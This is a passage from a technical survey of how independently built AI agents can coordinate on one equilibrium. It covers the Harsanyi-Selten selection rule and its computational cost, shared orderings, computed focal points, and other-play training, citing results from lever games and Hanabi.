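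The 1988 rule avoids this difficulty. Its candidates come from sets of actions that contain all best responses to each other, and in this game every such set includes f for both players. If the partner plays f or names a variable or condition, f is the best response. If the partner names a value, the best response is to name another variable or a condition that the value does not meet, and the best response to that is again f. Both playing f is therefore the only candidate, and the rule selects it without solving the puzzle. However, the agents then get 0 each, even if there is an equilibrium that would give them 1.

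The best equilibrium is much easier to find in a fully cooperative game. All players receive the same payoff, so an agent can scan the payoff table for the largest entry, which is an equilibrium because no player can gain by changing its action. The scan takes time proportional to the size of the table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ combinations of actions.

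### The cost of finding and respecting symmetries

Several entries may tie for the largest, as in the lever game, and a rule that ignores labels must then treat the tied actions alike. The 1988 rule does this without listing the game's symmetries. A developer may need to find those symmetries to design another rule or to check whether two agents have the same game under different labels.

Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether a game has any symmetry, apart from leaving everything as it is, is as hard as graph automorphism, the problem of deciding whether some of a network's nodes can be renamed without changing its connections. A network can be turned into a game in which two players each name a node and the payoffs depend only on whether the nodes are the same, neighbours or unconnected. Renaming the actions without changing the payoffs then amounts to renaming the nodes without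 changing the connections. Deciding whether two games are isomorphic is as hard as graph isomorphism. Both results hold even when the two players have identical or directly opposed interests.

Finding a game's symmetries is hard only when the number of actions grows for several players at once. If the number of actions per player is capped, a computer can find all symmetries in polynomial time, even with many players. It can also quickly find the symmetries that only exchange players without renumbering actions, and those that only rearrange one player's actions.

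Computing an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is PPAD-complete, so in the worst case it is no harder than computing any equilibrium. But in a particular game, requiring symmetry can make an easy task hard. Tewolde and colleagues take a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and give both players an extra action. If exactly one player uses it, both get 2, and if both use it, both get −10. The equilibria in which only one player uses the extra action are easy to find, but they are not symmetric between the players. Any equilibrium that is symmetric must contain an equilibrium of the original game, which may be very hard to find.

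In fully cooperative games, computing an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries is CLS-complete. Without the symmetry requirement, it is enough to scan the payoff table for the largest entry, but that entry may violate a symmetry. Gradient methods do work, and CLS-completeness suggests that no fundamentally faster method exists.

Many symmetries can make the problem easier. Tewolde and colleagues group actions into orbits, which are sets of actions that the symmetries can exchange for one another. All actions in an orbit must have the same probability, so the computer has to find only one number per orbit. The lever game has two orbits, the nine good levers and the tenth lever. If q is the probability of pulling the tenth, the expected payoff is

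0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

This reduces ten probabilities to one. For a fixed number of orbits, the calculation takes polynomial time. It is also easy for two-player zero-sum games, even without identifying the symmetries first. Unfortunately, players hardly need a selection rule in those games.

### A modified rule on 1,487 games

In practice, a version of the Harsanyi–Selten rule can handle many small games. *General Social Agents* applied such a version to 1,500 symmetric two-player games, drawn at random from a family of 883,320. In each game, both players pick a whole number from a range. Each player receives points that depend on their own number, plus a possible bonus that depends on both numbers, for example if they match or add up to an even number. The ranges contain between 6 and 21 numbers, so the largest payoff tables have 441 cells.

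The open-source package Gambit computed the equilibria, and the modified rule returned exactly one for 1,487 of the 1,500 games. The code did not converge for the other 13. Of the 1,487 games, 467 had only one symmetric equilibrium, so they needed no selection. One of the 1,500 games had 10,051 symmetric equilibria. Having many equilibria is therefore not an obstacle in itself, as long as the game is small enough for a computer to list them.

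*General Social Agents* describes two small changes to the 1988 procedure, both to ensure a symmetric result, but the published pseudocode differs further from the rule in Harsanyi and Selten's book. It has no cells or formations and starts from the full list of equilibria. It drops a group of equilibria if another group's worst payoffs are better for both players. After also removing the asymmetric groups, it chooses among the rest using a numerical index of risk instead of Harsanyi and Selten's pairwise comparison. Tracing starts from equal probabilities for all actions, but the procedure hardly ever reaches it because the earlier steps settle the vast majority of games. The run therefore provides little evidence about how much computation tracing requires, which is the step that Goldberg and colleagues proved hard.

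The games are also tiny by the standards of most AI systems. If two agents play the lever game twice and see each other's first choice before the second round, a complete plan specifies a first lever and then a second lever for each of the partner's ten possible first choices. Each agent therefore has 10 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹¹ plans, compared with at most 21 in the run.

### Why approximation can break a protocol

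Two agents can fail completely to coordinate if each computes an almost perfect approximation of a different equilibrium. This limits the usual engineering approach to hard problems, which is to accept a good approximate answer, such as a delivery route that is 1 per cent too long.

The lever game shows how this could happen. Suppose both agents use only strategies that respect the symmetries, and improve q, the probability of pulling the tenth lever, step by step. The expected payoff rises with q when q is above 1/9.1 (about 0.11) and falls when it is below. An agent that starts with equal probabilities for all ten levers has q = 0.1, so it moves towards q = 0 and ends up choosing at random among the nine good levers. An agent that starts with equal probabilities for the two orbits has q = 0.5, so it moves to q = 1 and pulls the tenth lever. If one agent starts each way, they never pull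 the same lever and always get 0, even though both starting points are sensible and both calculations are correct.

Stopping early can have the same effect. In the stag hunt trace with initial beliefs of 95 and 50 per cent, the first player switches from Stag to Hare at t ≈ 0.08. If the first agent runs out of time at t = 0.05 and acts on its current result, it plays Stag while the second agent, having completed the trace, plays Hare. The first agent then gets 0 instead of 7. A time limit in seconds is dangerous because a faster computer gets further along the path. A limit on the number of steps would at least stop identical programs at the same point.

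Rounding errors can make equal payoffs look different. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in that order gives exactly 1, but adding 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives slightly less. Two agents that add the same payoffs in different orders could therefore disagree about whether one equilibrium payoff-dominates another. In two-player games whose payoffs are fractions, agents can avoid this by computing with exact fractions. With three or more players, a game's only equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, which fractions can only approximate.

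The order in which a solver lists the equilibria can also decide ties. In *General Social Agents*, if several groups tie on the index of risk, the code takes the first one. Ties arise easily because the index is zero for every symmetric equilibrium in which the players do not randomize. In the lever game, the payoff filter would leave the nine equilibria on the good levers, all with an index of zero, and the code would choose whichever came first. Two agents with the same selection code but different solvers could therefore pull different levers. On the reading of its tie-breaking clause given earlier, the original 1988 rule would have an agent pull the tenth lever, which would match neither of them.

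Path-following software can also be inaccurate. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, warn that an earlier path-following method may have difficulty reaching the desired accuracy when computing sequential equilibria, a stricter type of equilibrium for games with several moves. It is unclear how often such differences would make real agents miscoordinate, because the failures described here are constructed examples and *General Social Agents* did not compare its results with those of a second solver.

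### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is for all developers to use the same reference implementation. It would have to fix the solver version, the arithmetic, the starting point, the order of the equilibria and what to do if the calculation fails. Even a bug would not harm coordination if all agents shared it and the output was still an equilibrium. But a shared program does not make hard games faster to solve, and agents must give it the game in the same form unless its output does not depend on the form. For small games like those in *General Social Agents*, a shared implementation is probably the best way to use the 1988 rule.

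Developers could instead compute the solutions in advance and publish them in a table. The calculation could then take weeks. Anybody could check that an entry is an equilibrium, and nobody would need to check that tracing leads to it, because the table itself would be the standard. A table of 883,320 games is easy to store, but payoffs can take infinitely many values, so the agents will meet games that are not in it. They also have to recognise a listed game when its players or actions are labelled differently. Two players with four actions each allow 2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152 relabellings, which a computer can try one by one, but with ten actions each there are about 2.6 × 10¹³. Tables of larger games would need an isomorphism algorithm or an agreed way of labelling games.

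Another option is to limit the protocol to games that are easy to solve, such as those with few actions or few orbits. This could work well for a known task with a fixed set of manoeuvres, but the protocol would no longer cover every game. The agents would also need to agree on which games fall within the limit and what to do in the others.

For large games, a rule that needs less computation is more promising than a faster version of the 1988 rule. It must be easy to compute even in the worst case, which a simple description doesn't guarantee. For example, developers could agree to run the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic method for finding an equilibrium in two-player games, from a fixed starting point and play whatever it returns. But Goldberg and colleagues prove that finding any of the equilibria it can return is also PSPACE-complete. In fully cooperative games, agents can scan the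 payoff table once and choose whichever of the best entries comes first on a shared list, but this depends on labels that the 1988 rule is designed not to use.

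## Fixed orderings: choosing the first optimal action on a shared list

For agents that all receive the same payoff, a shared list is probably the simplest universal selection rule. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, distinguishes conventions that a designer imposes from those that agents learn. One of his imposed conventions is lexicographic, meaning that it sorts combinations of actions as a dictionary sorts words, by the first letter, then the second, and so on. The designer ranks the agents and their actions in advance. When a game comes up, each agent carries out the same steps:

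1. Calculate the payoff of every joint action (one action for each agent) and keep those that tie for the highest.
2. Among these, keep the joint actions in which the first-ranked agent's action comes earliest in the order.
3. Repeat this for the second-ranked agent, then the third, until one joint action is left.
4. Take your own part of that joint action.

Any two different joint actions differ in at least one agent's action, so the procedure always ends with exactly one joint action. This is an equilibrium because no other joint action gives any agent a higher payoff.

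In the lever game, suppose the list runs from lever 1 to lever 10, and lever 10 is the one that gives 0.9. The first step leaves the nine joint actions in which both agents pull the same lever from 1 to 9. The second step leaves only the one in which both pull lever 1, so each agent gets 1. A rule that ignores labels can give them at most 0.9. If all ten levers gave 1, the agents would still get 1 with the list, but only 0.1 with a rule that ignores labels. The order never lowers the agents' payoff, because they use it only to choose among joint actions that are already optimal. Even if lever 10 came first on the list, they would discard it in the first step.

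The ranking of the agents matters when they have to do different things. Suppose two robots each need to go through one of two doorways, and each doorway has room for only one robot. It is optimal for robot A to go left and B right, or the other way round. If both robots rank A before B and left before right, A goes left and B goes right. But if each developer's software lists its own robot first, as programs often do, both robots go left and collide.

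The agents therefore have to share three things. Their models of the game must be similar enough that they find the same optimal joint actions, though they may disagree about how bad the other joint actions are. They must use the same names, so that "lever 1" or "robot A" refers to the same physical thing for each agent. And they must list the agents and actions in the same order.

Boutilier models tasks that involve a series of decisions as multiagent Markov decision processes. In each state, the agents' joint action determines their common reward and the probabilities of the next state. The payoff in the first step of the procedure then includes the rewards the agents can expect later. Boutilier focuses on breaking the problem up so that a designer can impose a convention separately in each state. In the two-round lever game, the agents then compare only 100 joint actions in each round,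 instead of 10¹¹ complete plans each, and they pull lever 1 twice for a total of 2.

Agents could also settle each case as it arises. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) give the example of two mobile robots on a collision course, which could ask a central traffic controller for advice or negotiate an agreement that each moves slightly to its right. Shoham and Tennenholtz consider both methods useful but point out that requests may overwhelm the controller, or the robots may have to negotiate at every step. Rules fixed in advance reduce the number of cases that need a controller or negotiation.

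### What shared labels are worth

The list achieves the higher payoff by dropping the requirement that a protocol give the same answer to agents whose versions of a game are labelled differently. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the labels are to match.

Suppose two agents in the lever game use the same names with probability r, and otherwise use unrelated names. With unrelated names, each agent's first optimal lever is in effect a random choice among the nine good ones, so they still match one time in nine. Their expected payoff from using the list is

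r + (1 − r)/9.

This is more than the 0.9 they could get from the tenth lever only if r is above 0.8875. Agents that are 80 per cent sure of sharing names would do better to ignore the names and pull the tenth lever. But if all ten levers have a payoff of 1, even a small chance of sharing names makes using the list better than choosing at random. Labels are therefore most valuable in games where the agents can't use the payoffs to coordinate.

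This calculation assumes that the agents have the same interests. When people's interests differ, labels help them less. Isoni and colleagues discuss evidence that a payoff difference of as little as 2 per cent can reduce coordination below the rate expected from random choice. Agents that all follow the same list would still match in such games, but their developers might not accept the list.

### Computing which option stands out

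Agents without an agreed order can instead choose the option that stands out most. Sarit Kraus, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Maier Fenster developed this idea for artificial agents, publishing simulations in 1995 and a longer treatment, *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions*, in 2000. One of their test problems is a robot rendezvous, in which two robots that cannot communicate have to choose the same object from a small set.

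The robots compare the objects' properties and look for an object that is the only one with some property, the only one without it, the most central or the most extreme. These criteria do not depend on the task. Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster model the search with decision theory, which ranks the objects, and with step-logic, which represents reasoning as a process that takes time.

Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010), in *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination*, give a simple formula for a later version. It uses four rules:

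- Centrality favours the option in the middle.
- Extremeness favours options such as the largest and the smallest.
- Firstness favours the nearest option or the first on a list.
- Singularity favours options that differ from the rest, for example in colour.

If v(r, c) is the score that rule r gives to option c, the option's focality value is

FV(c) = (sum of v(r, c) over all rules r) / (number of rules).

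The agent chooses the option with the highest value. In an example from Zuckerman and colleagues, two players are rewarded if they pick the same number from 15, 18, 100, 8 and 13. The number 100 gets three points, one each for being in the middle of the list, being the largest and having an unusual number of digits. The numbers 15, 8 and 13 get two points each (13 is the only prime and one of only two odd numbers), and 18 gets none, so the agent chooses 100.

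The robots here use shared descriptions instead of a shared list. A robot does not need to know what its partner calls an object, but both must notice the same properties and score them the same way. Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations of the rules, or other weights, would lead to different values.

According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the robots in the original rendezvous simulations found focal points in "a very high percentage of cases", though they do not give an exact rate. They find this unsurprising, because two agents that run the same algorithm are bound to reach the same answer. Developers want this from a protocol, but it makes the simulations weak evidence about agents whose sensors or models differ, which is the harder case for separately built agents.

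Experiments with people show that fixed scores are a poor substitute for a shared standard when the partner doesn't know the scores. In one game from Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein's *Using Focal Point Learning to Improve Tactic Coordination in Human-Machine Interactions*, 82 students each tried to choose the same candidate as an unknown partner from a list of five. The program gave a high singularity score to, for instance, the only woman among men. In two other games, players chose among piles of money on a coloured board or shapes in a row. Across these games, an agent that learned from human choices how much weight to give each rule made correct predictions at a 35 per cent higher rate than one with fixed scores.

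### When the agents use different names

A shared list can fail completely if the agents name the actions differently. Suppose two robots face each other across a row of ten levers, and each numbers the levers from its own left. The lever that pays 0.9 is at the first robot's far right. The first robot pulls its lever 1, which is optimal. The second robot's lever 1 is the 0.9 lever, so it pulls its lever 2 instead, which is the first robot's lever 9. Both get 0, although they agree on every payoff and follow the same written order. Alphabetical order, which some language-model agents use when they have no agreed list, has the same weakness.

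Centrality solves this case because the middle one of the nine good levers is the same from either side, even though one robot calls it lever 5 and the other calls it lever 6. Both robots pull it and get a payoff of 1.

However, some of the focal-point rules depend on the agent's point of view. If one agent reads Zuckerman and colleagues' five numbers in reverse, 13 comes first and gains a third point, so it ties with 100. In their game with piles of money, all players start from the same square, so they agree on which pile is nearest, but two robots approaching from different directions may disagree. Developers who want a protocol that still works after renaming should probably leave out firstness or define it from a fixed landmark.

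### When one agent sees an option the other does not

A shared list usually still works when one agent cannot see every option. If the second agent in the lever game cannot see lever 7, both agents still pull lever 1. Coordination fails only if the missing option is part of the joint action that the list selects. If the second agent cannot see lever 1, it pulls lever 2 while the first agent pulls lever 1, and both get 0. If the missing lever is equally likely to be any of the nine good ones, the agents coordinate eight times out of nine.

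Computed focal points are more fragile because every option affects how much the others stand out. Suppose the second agent does not see 18, the least prominent of the five numbers. The remaining four have no middle number, so 100 loses a point and ties with 8, which is the smallest number and the only one with a single digit. 100 also ends up in a tie if the missing number is 15, 8 or 13. If the agent does not see 100, it chooses 8.

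Zuckerman and colleagues call the gap between the two highest values the focality difference, and use it to measure how easy a game is. In the example, the gap before averaging is only one point, and a larger gap would leave more room for error. Agents could follow the focal point only when the gap is large and use a fallback otherwise. But an agent with a missing option may also calculate a different gap, and use the fallback when its partner does not.

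Robots are likely to face this problem because they often see only part of their surroundings. At the Japanese workshop MACC'95 (1995), researchers presented a simulator in which robots with a limited field of view use focal points to reach the same object at the same time.

An agent can also see all the options but miss a property. The philosopher and economist Michael Bacharach used the term "availability" for the probability that a player notices a given feature. In an example from Zuckerman and colleagues, the colours of eight bricks are easy to see, but an agent may not notice that one brick is made of a different material. If two agents each have an independent 90 per cent chance of noticing the odd brick, both notice it only 81 per cent of the time. The list avoids this problem because it uses only names and payoffs.

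### When the optimal sets differ slightly

Small errors in the payoffs can do as much harm as an option missing from the list. Suppose the first agent calculates a payoff of 1 for all nine good levers, while the second calculates 0.999 for lever 1 and 1 for the other eight. The second agent discards lever 1 in the first step and pulls lever 2, while the first agent pulls lever 1, so both lose the whole payoff. The same error on lever 7 would have done no harm, because both agents would still have pulled lever 1.

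This problem is worse for agents that estimate payoffs from data, because their estimates will almost never tie exactly. Each agent then finds a single best joint action, which leaves no tie for the order to break. With independent errors of this size in the lever game, the two agents in effect choose at random among the nine good levers.

Agents can remedy this by treating payoffs within some tolerance τ of the best as tied. If every payoff estimate is wrong by at most e, an agent's estimate of a joint action's shortfall from the best can be wrong by up to 2e. Two agents therefore keep the same joint actions as long as none has a true shortfall between τ − 2e and τ + 2e. In the lever game with e = 0.001 and τ = 0.05, this range runs from 0.048 to 0.052. The nine good levers have a shortfall of 0 and the tenth has a shortfall of 0.1, so both agents keep the nine and pull lever 1.

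The tolerance does not help if a joint action falls inside that range, because one agent may keep the action and the other may discard it. A wider tolerance can also lower the payoff. With τ = 0.15, both agents would keep the tenth lever, and if it came first on the list they would get 0.9 instead of 1. In other games, a joint action that is only nearly optimal may not be an equilibrium. The developers have to agree on both the order and τ, and ideally τ falls in a clear gap between good and bad options.

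For computed focal points, the effect of a small disagreement about which options are optimal depends on when the agents remove the inferior ones. If they remove them before scoring, the disagreement has the same effect as a missing option. In the example, if one agent wrongly considers 18 slightly inferior and removes it, that agent is left with the tie between 100 and 8. It is safer to score all five numbers first and then choose the highest-scoring optimal one. Both agents then choose 100 even if they disagree about 18, but they can still fail to match if they disagree about whether 100 is optimal.

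## Other-play and why it needs a tie-breaking rule

A shared list works only if the agents use the same names for their actions, and computed focal points work only if the agents notice the same properties. Other-play, a training method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs neither. It assumes that developers can agree on a learning method but have no common labels for a game's actions, observations or states. Each developer privately trains a whole team of agents, and one member of that team is later paired with other developers' agents. The training rewards strategies that still work when the partner uses different labels.

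### Shuffling the partner's strategy

Let π = (π₁, π₂) be a joint strategy for two agents, and let J(π₁, π₂) be the payoff they can expect together. Self-play looks for the π with the highest J. Other-play applies a random symmetry of the game to each agent's strategy and looks for the π with the highest average payoff:

J_OP(π) = E[J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂))].

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are independent draws, each equally likely to be any of the game's symmetries. If φ₁ exchanges levers 4 and 7, then φ₁(π₁) pulls lever 7 wherever π₁ pulls lever 4. The draws must be independent because applying the same symmetry to both agents only renames the game and leaves the payoff unchanged. For the same reason, applying a random symmetry to just one of the two strategies is enough.

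If both agents pull lever 4 under π in the lever game, shuffling makes each pull one of the nine good levers at random, so they match one time in nine and J_OP is 1/9, or about 0.11. If both agents pull the tenth lever under π, no symmetry changes this, and J_OP is 0.9. Other-play therefore selects the tenth lever, which self-play would never choose. Hu and colleagues confirmed this with 30 random seeds. Unlike the self-play agents, their other-play agents scored as well with agents from other runs as in training, 0.9 in both cases.

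Training an agent with many different self-play partners does not have the same effect. Treutlein and colleagues point out that these partners are spread over the nine good levers, so the agent learns to choose among those and ignore the tenth.

Other-play is easy to add to existing training software. At the start of each practice game, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent and uses it to translate the agent's observations and to translate its actions back. The agents then learn with an ordinary self-play algorithm, but each sees a differently labelled version of the game.

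Hu and colleagues also argue that developers have no reason to abandon other-play. Without labels, a developer cannot control which of several symmetrical strategies its training run produces, so all of them are equally likely. Other-play gives the highest payoff possible under this restriction, so if one developer uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too. This argument assumes that only one strategy has the highest J_OP, counting relabelled versions of a strategy as the same strategy.

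### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The players build five coloured stacks in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points. They lose a life each time they play a card out of order, and the game ends after three such mistakes. A player can use up a hint to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. If the players have a convention, a hint can also mean something more, such as "play your second card".

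Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries. Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), then the leading learning algorithm for the game. They also tried a version in which the agent also learns to predict whether its own cards are playable. For each method, they trained 12 agents, with three random seeds for each of four network designs, and paired them with each other.

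| Training method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play hardly lowered the self-play score and greatly improved cross-play. But the prediction task alone improved cross-play even more, although it has nothing to do with symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about the cards.

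They then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played once with the best other-play agent and once with a published self-play agent, without knowing how either worked. The average score was 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. People lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. On the same decks, the other-play agent did better in 15 cases, tied in 2 and did worse in 3.

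Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and 20 games per agent is a small sample. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good cross-play score among such similar agents is weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people.

Other-play also left some arbitrary conventions in place. One trained agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours cannot remove this convention, because it is the same for every colour. If another agent uses every colour hint to mean something else, each does well under other-play, but they misunderstand each other when they play together.

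### Developers without common labels

Treutlein and colleagues suspect that conventions like this, rather than imperfect training, explain why basic other-play still scored about 8 points less in cross-play than in self-play. To study the problem, they define the label-free coordination game. The players are the developers, whom they call principals, and a developer's strategy is a learning algorithm. Each game proceeds as follows:

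1. Each developer receives a version of the same cooperative game with randomly chosen labels.
2. The developer runs its algorithm on this version and obtains a joint strategy for all the agents.
3. It keeps the part for its own agent and discards the rest.
4. The agents from all the developers play the original game together, and every developer receives their common payoff.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that gives the highest payoff if all developers use it. A shared list of levers would do badly because the developers' labels are unrelated.

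The game that causes trouble for other-play has two levers and two rounds. In each round both agents pull a lever, and they get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Before the second round, each agent sees which lever the other pulled.

In the first round the agents can only choose at random, so they match half the time. After a mismatch, they match in the next round only if exactly one of them changes lever, and they have no shared label for deciding which one. If each changes with probability p, they match with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. The best they can do is choose at random again, for an expected payoff of 0 in the second round.

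After a match, however, they have a common reference point. They can both pull the same lever again, or both switch to the other. Either plan guarantees a second match. The table shows the total payoff over the two rounds, using the expected payoff where the agents choose at random.

| First round | Both agents repeat after a match, or both switch | One repeats and the other switches |
|---|---|---|
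| Match (probability 1/2) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Mismatch (probability 1/2) | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Other-play cannot choose between the two plans. Swapping the levers' names leaves both "repeat" and "switch" unchanged, so shuffling the names during training never pairs one plan with the other. Both plans achieve the maximum J_OP of 0.5. If each developer's run is equally likely to find either plan, their agents average 0, the same as pulling levers at random in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues use this example to prove that an algorithm can maximise the other-play objective without being optimal for the label-free problem. With ten levers the ambiguity disappears, because "switch" no longer identifies a single lever.

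### A shared tie-breaking function

Their remedy is for all developers to share a tie-breaking function that scores the strategies with the highest J_OP. Each developer computes these strategies and selects the one with the highest score. There must always be a single winner, apart from differences that don't matter under other-play, and the winners in differently labelled versions of a game must be equivalent. In the two-lever game, one suitable function measures how strongly the actions in the two rounds are correlated, so "repeat" scores highest whatever the levers are called.

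Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with such a function is optimal in the label-free coordination problem, and that it is an equilibrium for all developers to use it.

The proof of optimality uses the fact that random labels shuffle each agent's strategy just as the formula for J_OP does, so no algorithm that all developers use can score above the highest J_OP. Developers who share a tie-breaking function reach this limit because they all select the same strategy, apart from relabelling.

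The equilibrium result follows because the developers share a payoff. Suppose one developer could gain by changing its algorithm alone. Then they could all gain if each made that change with a small probability, so the common algorithm would not be optimal.

The equilibrium depends on which function the developers share. No developer gains by abandoning the shared function, but a different one would have worked equally well if everyone had used it. The developers therefore face their own lever game, where they have to match on one of many equally good functions. Unlike the agents, they can settle this once, in advance and in writing, for every game their agents will meet.

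### Ranking strategies with a random network

A function that compares correlations works for the two-lever game, but developers need one that also works for games they have not foreseen. Treutlein and colleagues use an untrained neural network whose weights come from a fixed random seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce it. The network turns the record of a played game into a number, much as a hash function turns a file into an identifying code. A strategy's score is the average of these numbers over many games played with it.

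The result must not depend on labels, so the program first renumbers the actions in each record in order of first appearance, starting from 0. If an agent pulls either lever twice, the record becomes 0, 0, and if it pulls one lever and then the other, the record becomes 0, 1. The program also shuffles the strategies with the game's symmetries and adds up the scores for every ordering of the agents.

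Each developer then trains K strategies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest score. With K = 1, the method is ordinary other-play.

For each of two games, Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 strategies and divided them into ten sets of 32, each representing one developer. They averaged the cross-play results over 20 seeds for the scoring network. In the two-lever game, training produced the two plans about equally often.

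Their other game has three levers and three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, the agents get 1 for matching on lever 1 or lever 2, and −1 otherwise. In the last round, they get 1 if the first agent pulls lever 3, whatever the second agent does. This last task gives the agents different roles, so a strategy can specify that one of them changes levers after a mismatch and the other stays. They then always match in the second round, and their total payoff averages 2. But a strategy must also specify which agent changes after a mismatch, and whether both repeat or switch after a match. These two choices produce four incompatible types of strategy.

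| Strategies trained per developer (K) | Cross-play in the two-lever game (best possible: 0.5) | Cross-play in the three-lever game (best possible: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

Each developer needs to train several strategies because it can select the favoured type only if training has produced it at least once. In the two-lever game, a developer with eight runs has only about a 1 in 256 chance of never producing the favoured type. In the three-lever game, the rarest type made up 16 per cent of the strategies. If the scoring network favours that type, about a quarter of developers with K = 8 will not have it, compared with 0.4 per cent with K = 32.

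The scoring network is not biased towards sensible strategies. It favoured "repeat", which Treutlein and colleagues consider the more reasonable plan, with only 4 of the 20 seeds. This does no harm if all developers use the same seed, since both plans yield 0.5. But if two developers drew their seeds separately, each with a one-in-five chance of favouring "repeat", they would choose the same plan only 68 per cent of the time and average 0.18.

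### Whether an arbitrary tie-break defeats the purpose

Treutlein and colleagues prove that a shared tie-breaking function is optimal, but argue that this is a reason to change the problem. Zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude arbitrary agreements between developers, and using a random network with a fixed seed to break ties is such an agreement. They would accept only functions based on a plausible general principle, such as repeating an action that has just worked.

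They also object that sometimes no tie-break is plausible. In the three-lever game, every optimal strategy designates one agent to change levers after a mismatch, but which agent it designates seems arbitrary. They would prefer both agents to choose at random then, as in the two-lever game. Choosing at random would lower the average payoff from 2 to 1.5, so no algorithm that is optimal in the label-free problem can learn to do it.

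Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose that developers share only high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, not seeds, parameters or code, and that each developer write its own program. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they do not formally define it.

But they also grant that tie-breaking may be feasible in some settings, such as when a central authority can recommend a function to all developers. A universal selection rule does the same thing. The disagreement is about what developers can arrange in advance, and the theorem holds either way. Vehicle manufacturers under one regulator could adopt a published seed as easily as a technical standard, and unlike a shared list, the seed would not require common names for every manoeuvre. The arbitrariness is harmless to these developers, and giving up a quarter of the payoff to avoid it would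 be hard to justify.

The objection is much stronger when an agent meets a person, or a program whose developer has never heard of the standard. Such a partner might guess "repeat what worked" but could not guess the output of a random network. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a tie-breaking function could use natural biases that all developers share, such as a preference for simplicity. Language models may have such biases too. For example, in a game from Hayler and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the middle of a row of equally good options. Developers could apply a principle like this first and use the random network only for the remaining ties. They would still have to specify the principle precisely, because two programs can measure simplicity differently.

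### Finding the symmetries automatically

Other-play also requires the game's symmetries as input. Finding them is easy in Hanabi, but in general it is as hard as graph isomorphism. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) train several self-play teams and look for relabellings that turn one team's strategy into another's, instead of searching the game itself. They use these relabellings in other-play to train new teams, and repeat the process until the teams do as well in cross-play as in self-play.

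The test is a game in which a robot signals its intention to a camera by moving to a position on a grid. Longer moves use more energy, and some intentions are more common than others. Without prior agreement, the best code uses the lowest-energy moves for the most common intentions. But different moves can use the same amount of energy, and self-play teams assign meanings to those moves arbitrarily. The method learned to ignore these arbitrary differences and did as well as other-play given the correct symmetries. This worked because the agents could coordinate on energy use rather than labels.

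*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) broadens what counts as a symmetry. It includes any relabelling that turns the best self-play strategies into equally good ones, even if the game then unfolds differently. Suppose two agents earn a reward of 1 by matching on either of two actions, but the reward comes immediately for one action and a step later for the other. Swapping the actions changes when the agents get the reward, so it isn't an ordinary symmetry, but it is an expected return symmetry because the total reward stays the same.

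In Hanabi, each simulated developer trained six self-play strategies and kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score. Other-play with these relabellings scored 21.64 in cross-play. With the same learning algorithm, other-play with all 120 colour symmetries scored 8.61 and plain self-play scored 4.02. The self-play score fell slightly, from 24.04 to 23.74. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm.

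The results in Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen where agents prepare food together, are less convincing because the agents became more compatible largely by getting much worse at the task. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28.

Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that their method still fails in the two-lever game, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". It does work with three levers and two rounds. After a match the agents repeat, since "switch" would leave two possibilities, and after a mismatch both move to the lever that neither has pulled. They match one time in three in the first round and always in the second, for an average of 4/3 matches. (The text gives −1 as the payoff for a mismatch, but the reported return of 4/3 fits a payoff of 0.)

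Muglich and colleagues also consider letting developers define the set of symmetries so that only one favoured strategy survives the shuffling. They rule this out because it would tailor the method to a particular game. A developer who did this would in effect be using the definition of symmetries to choose an equilibrium.

### More randomness during training

A much simpler method has since produced better results in Hanabi. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the available actions. Developers normally keep this bonus small and use it to encourage exploration. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, make it much larger. (Dec-POMDPs are the standard mathematical model of cooperative games in which each agent sees only part of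 the situation.)

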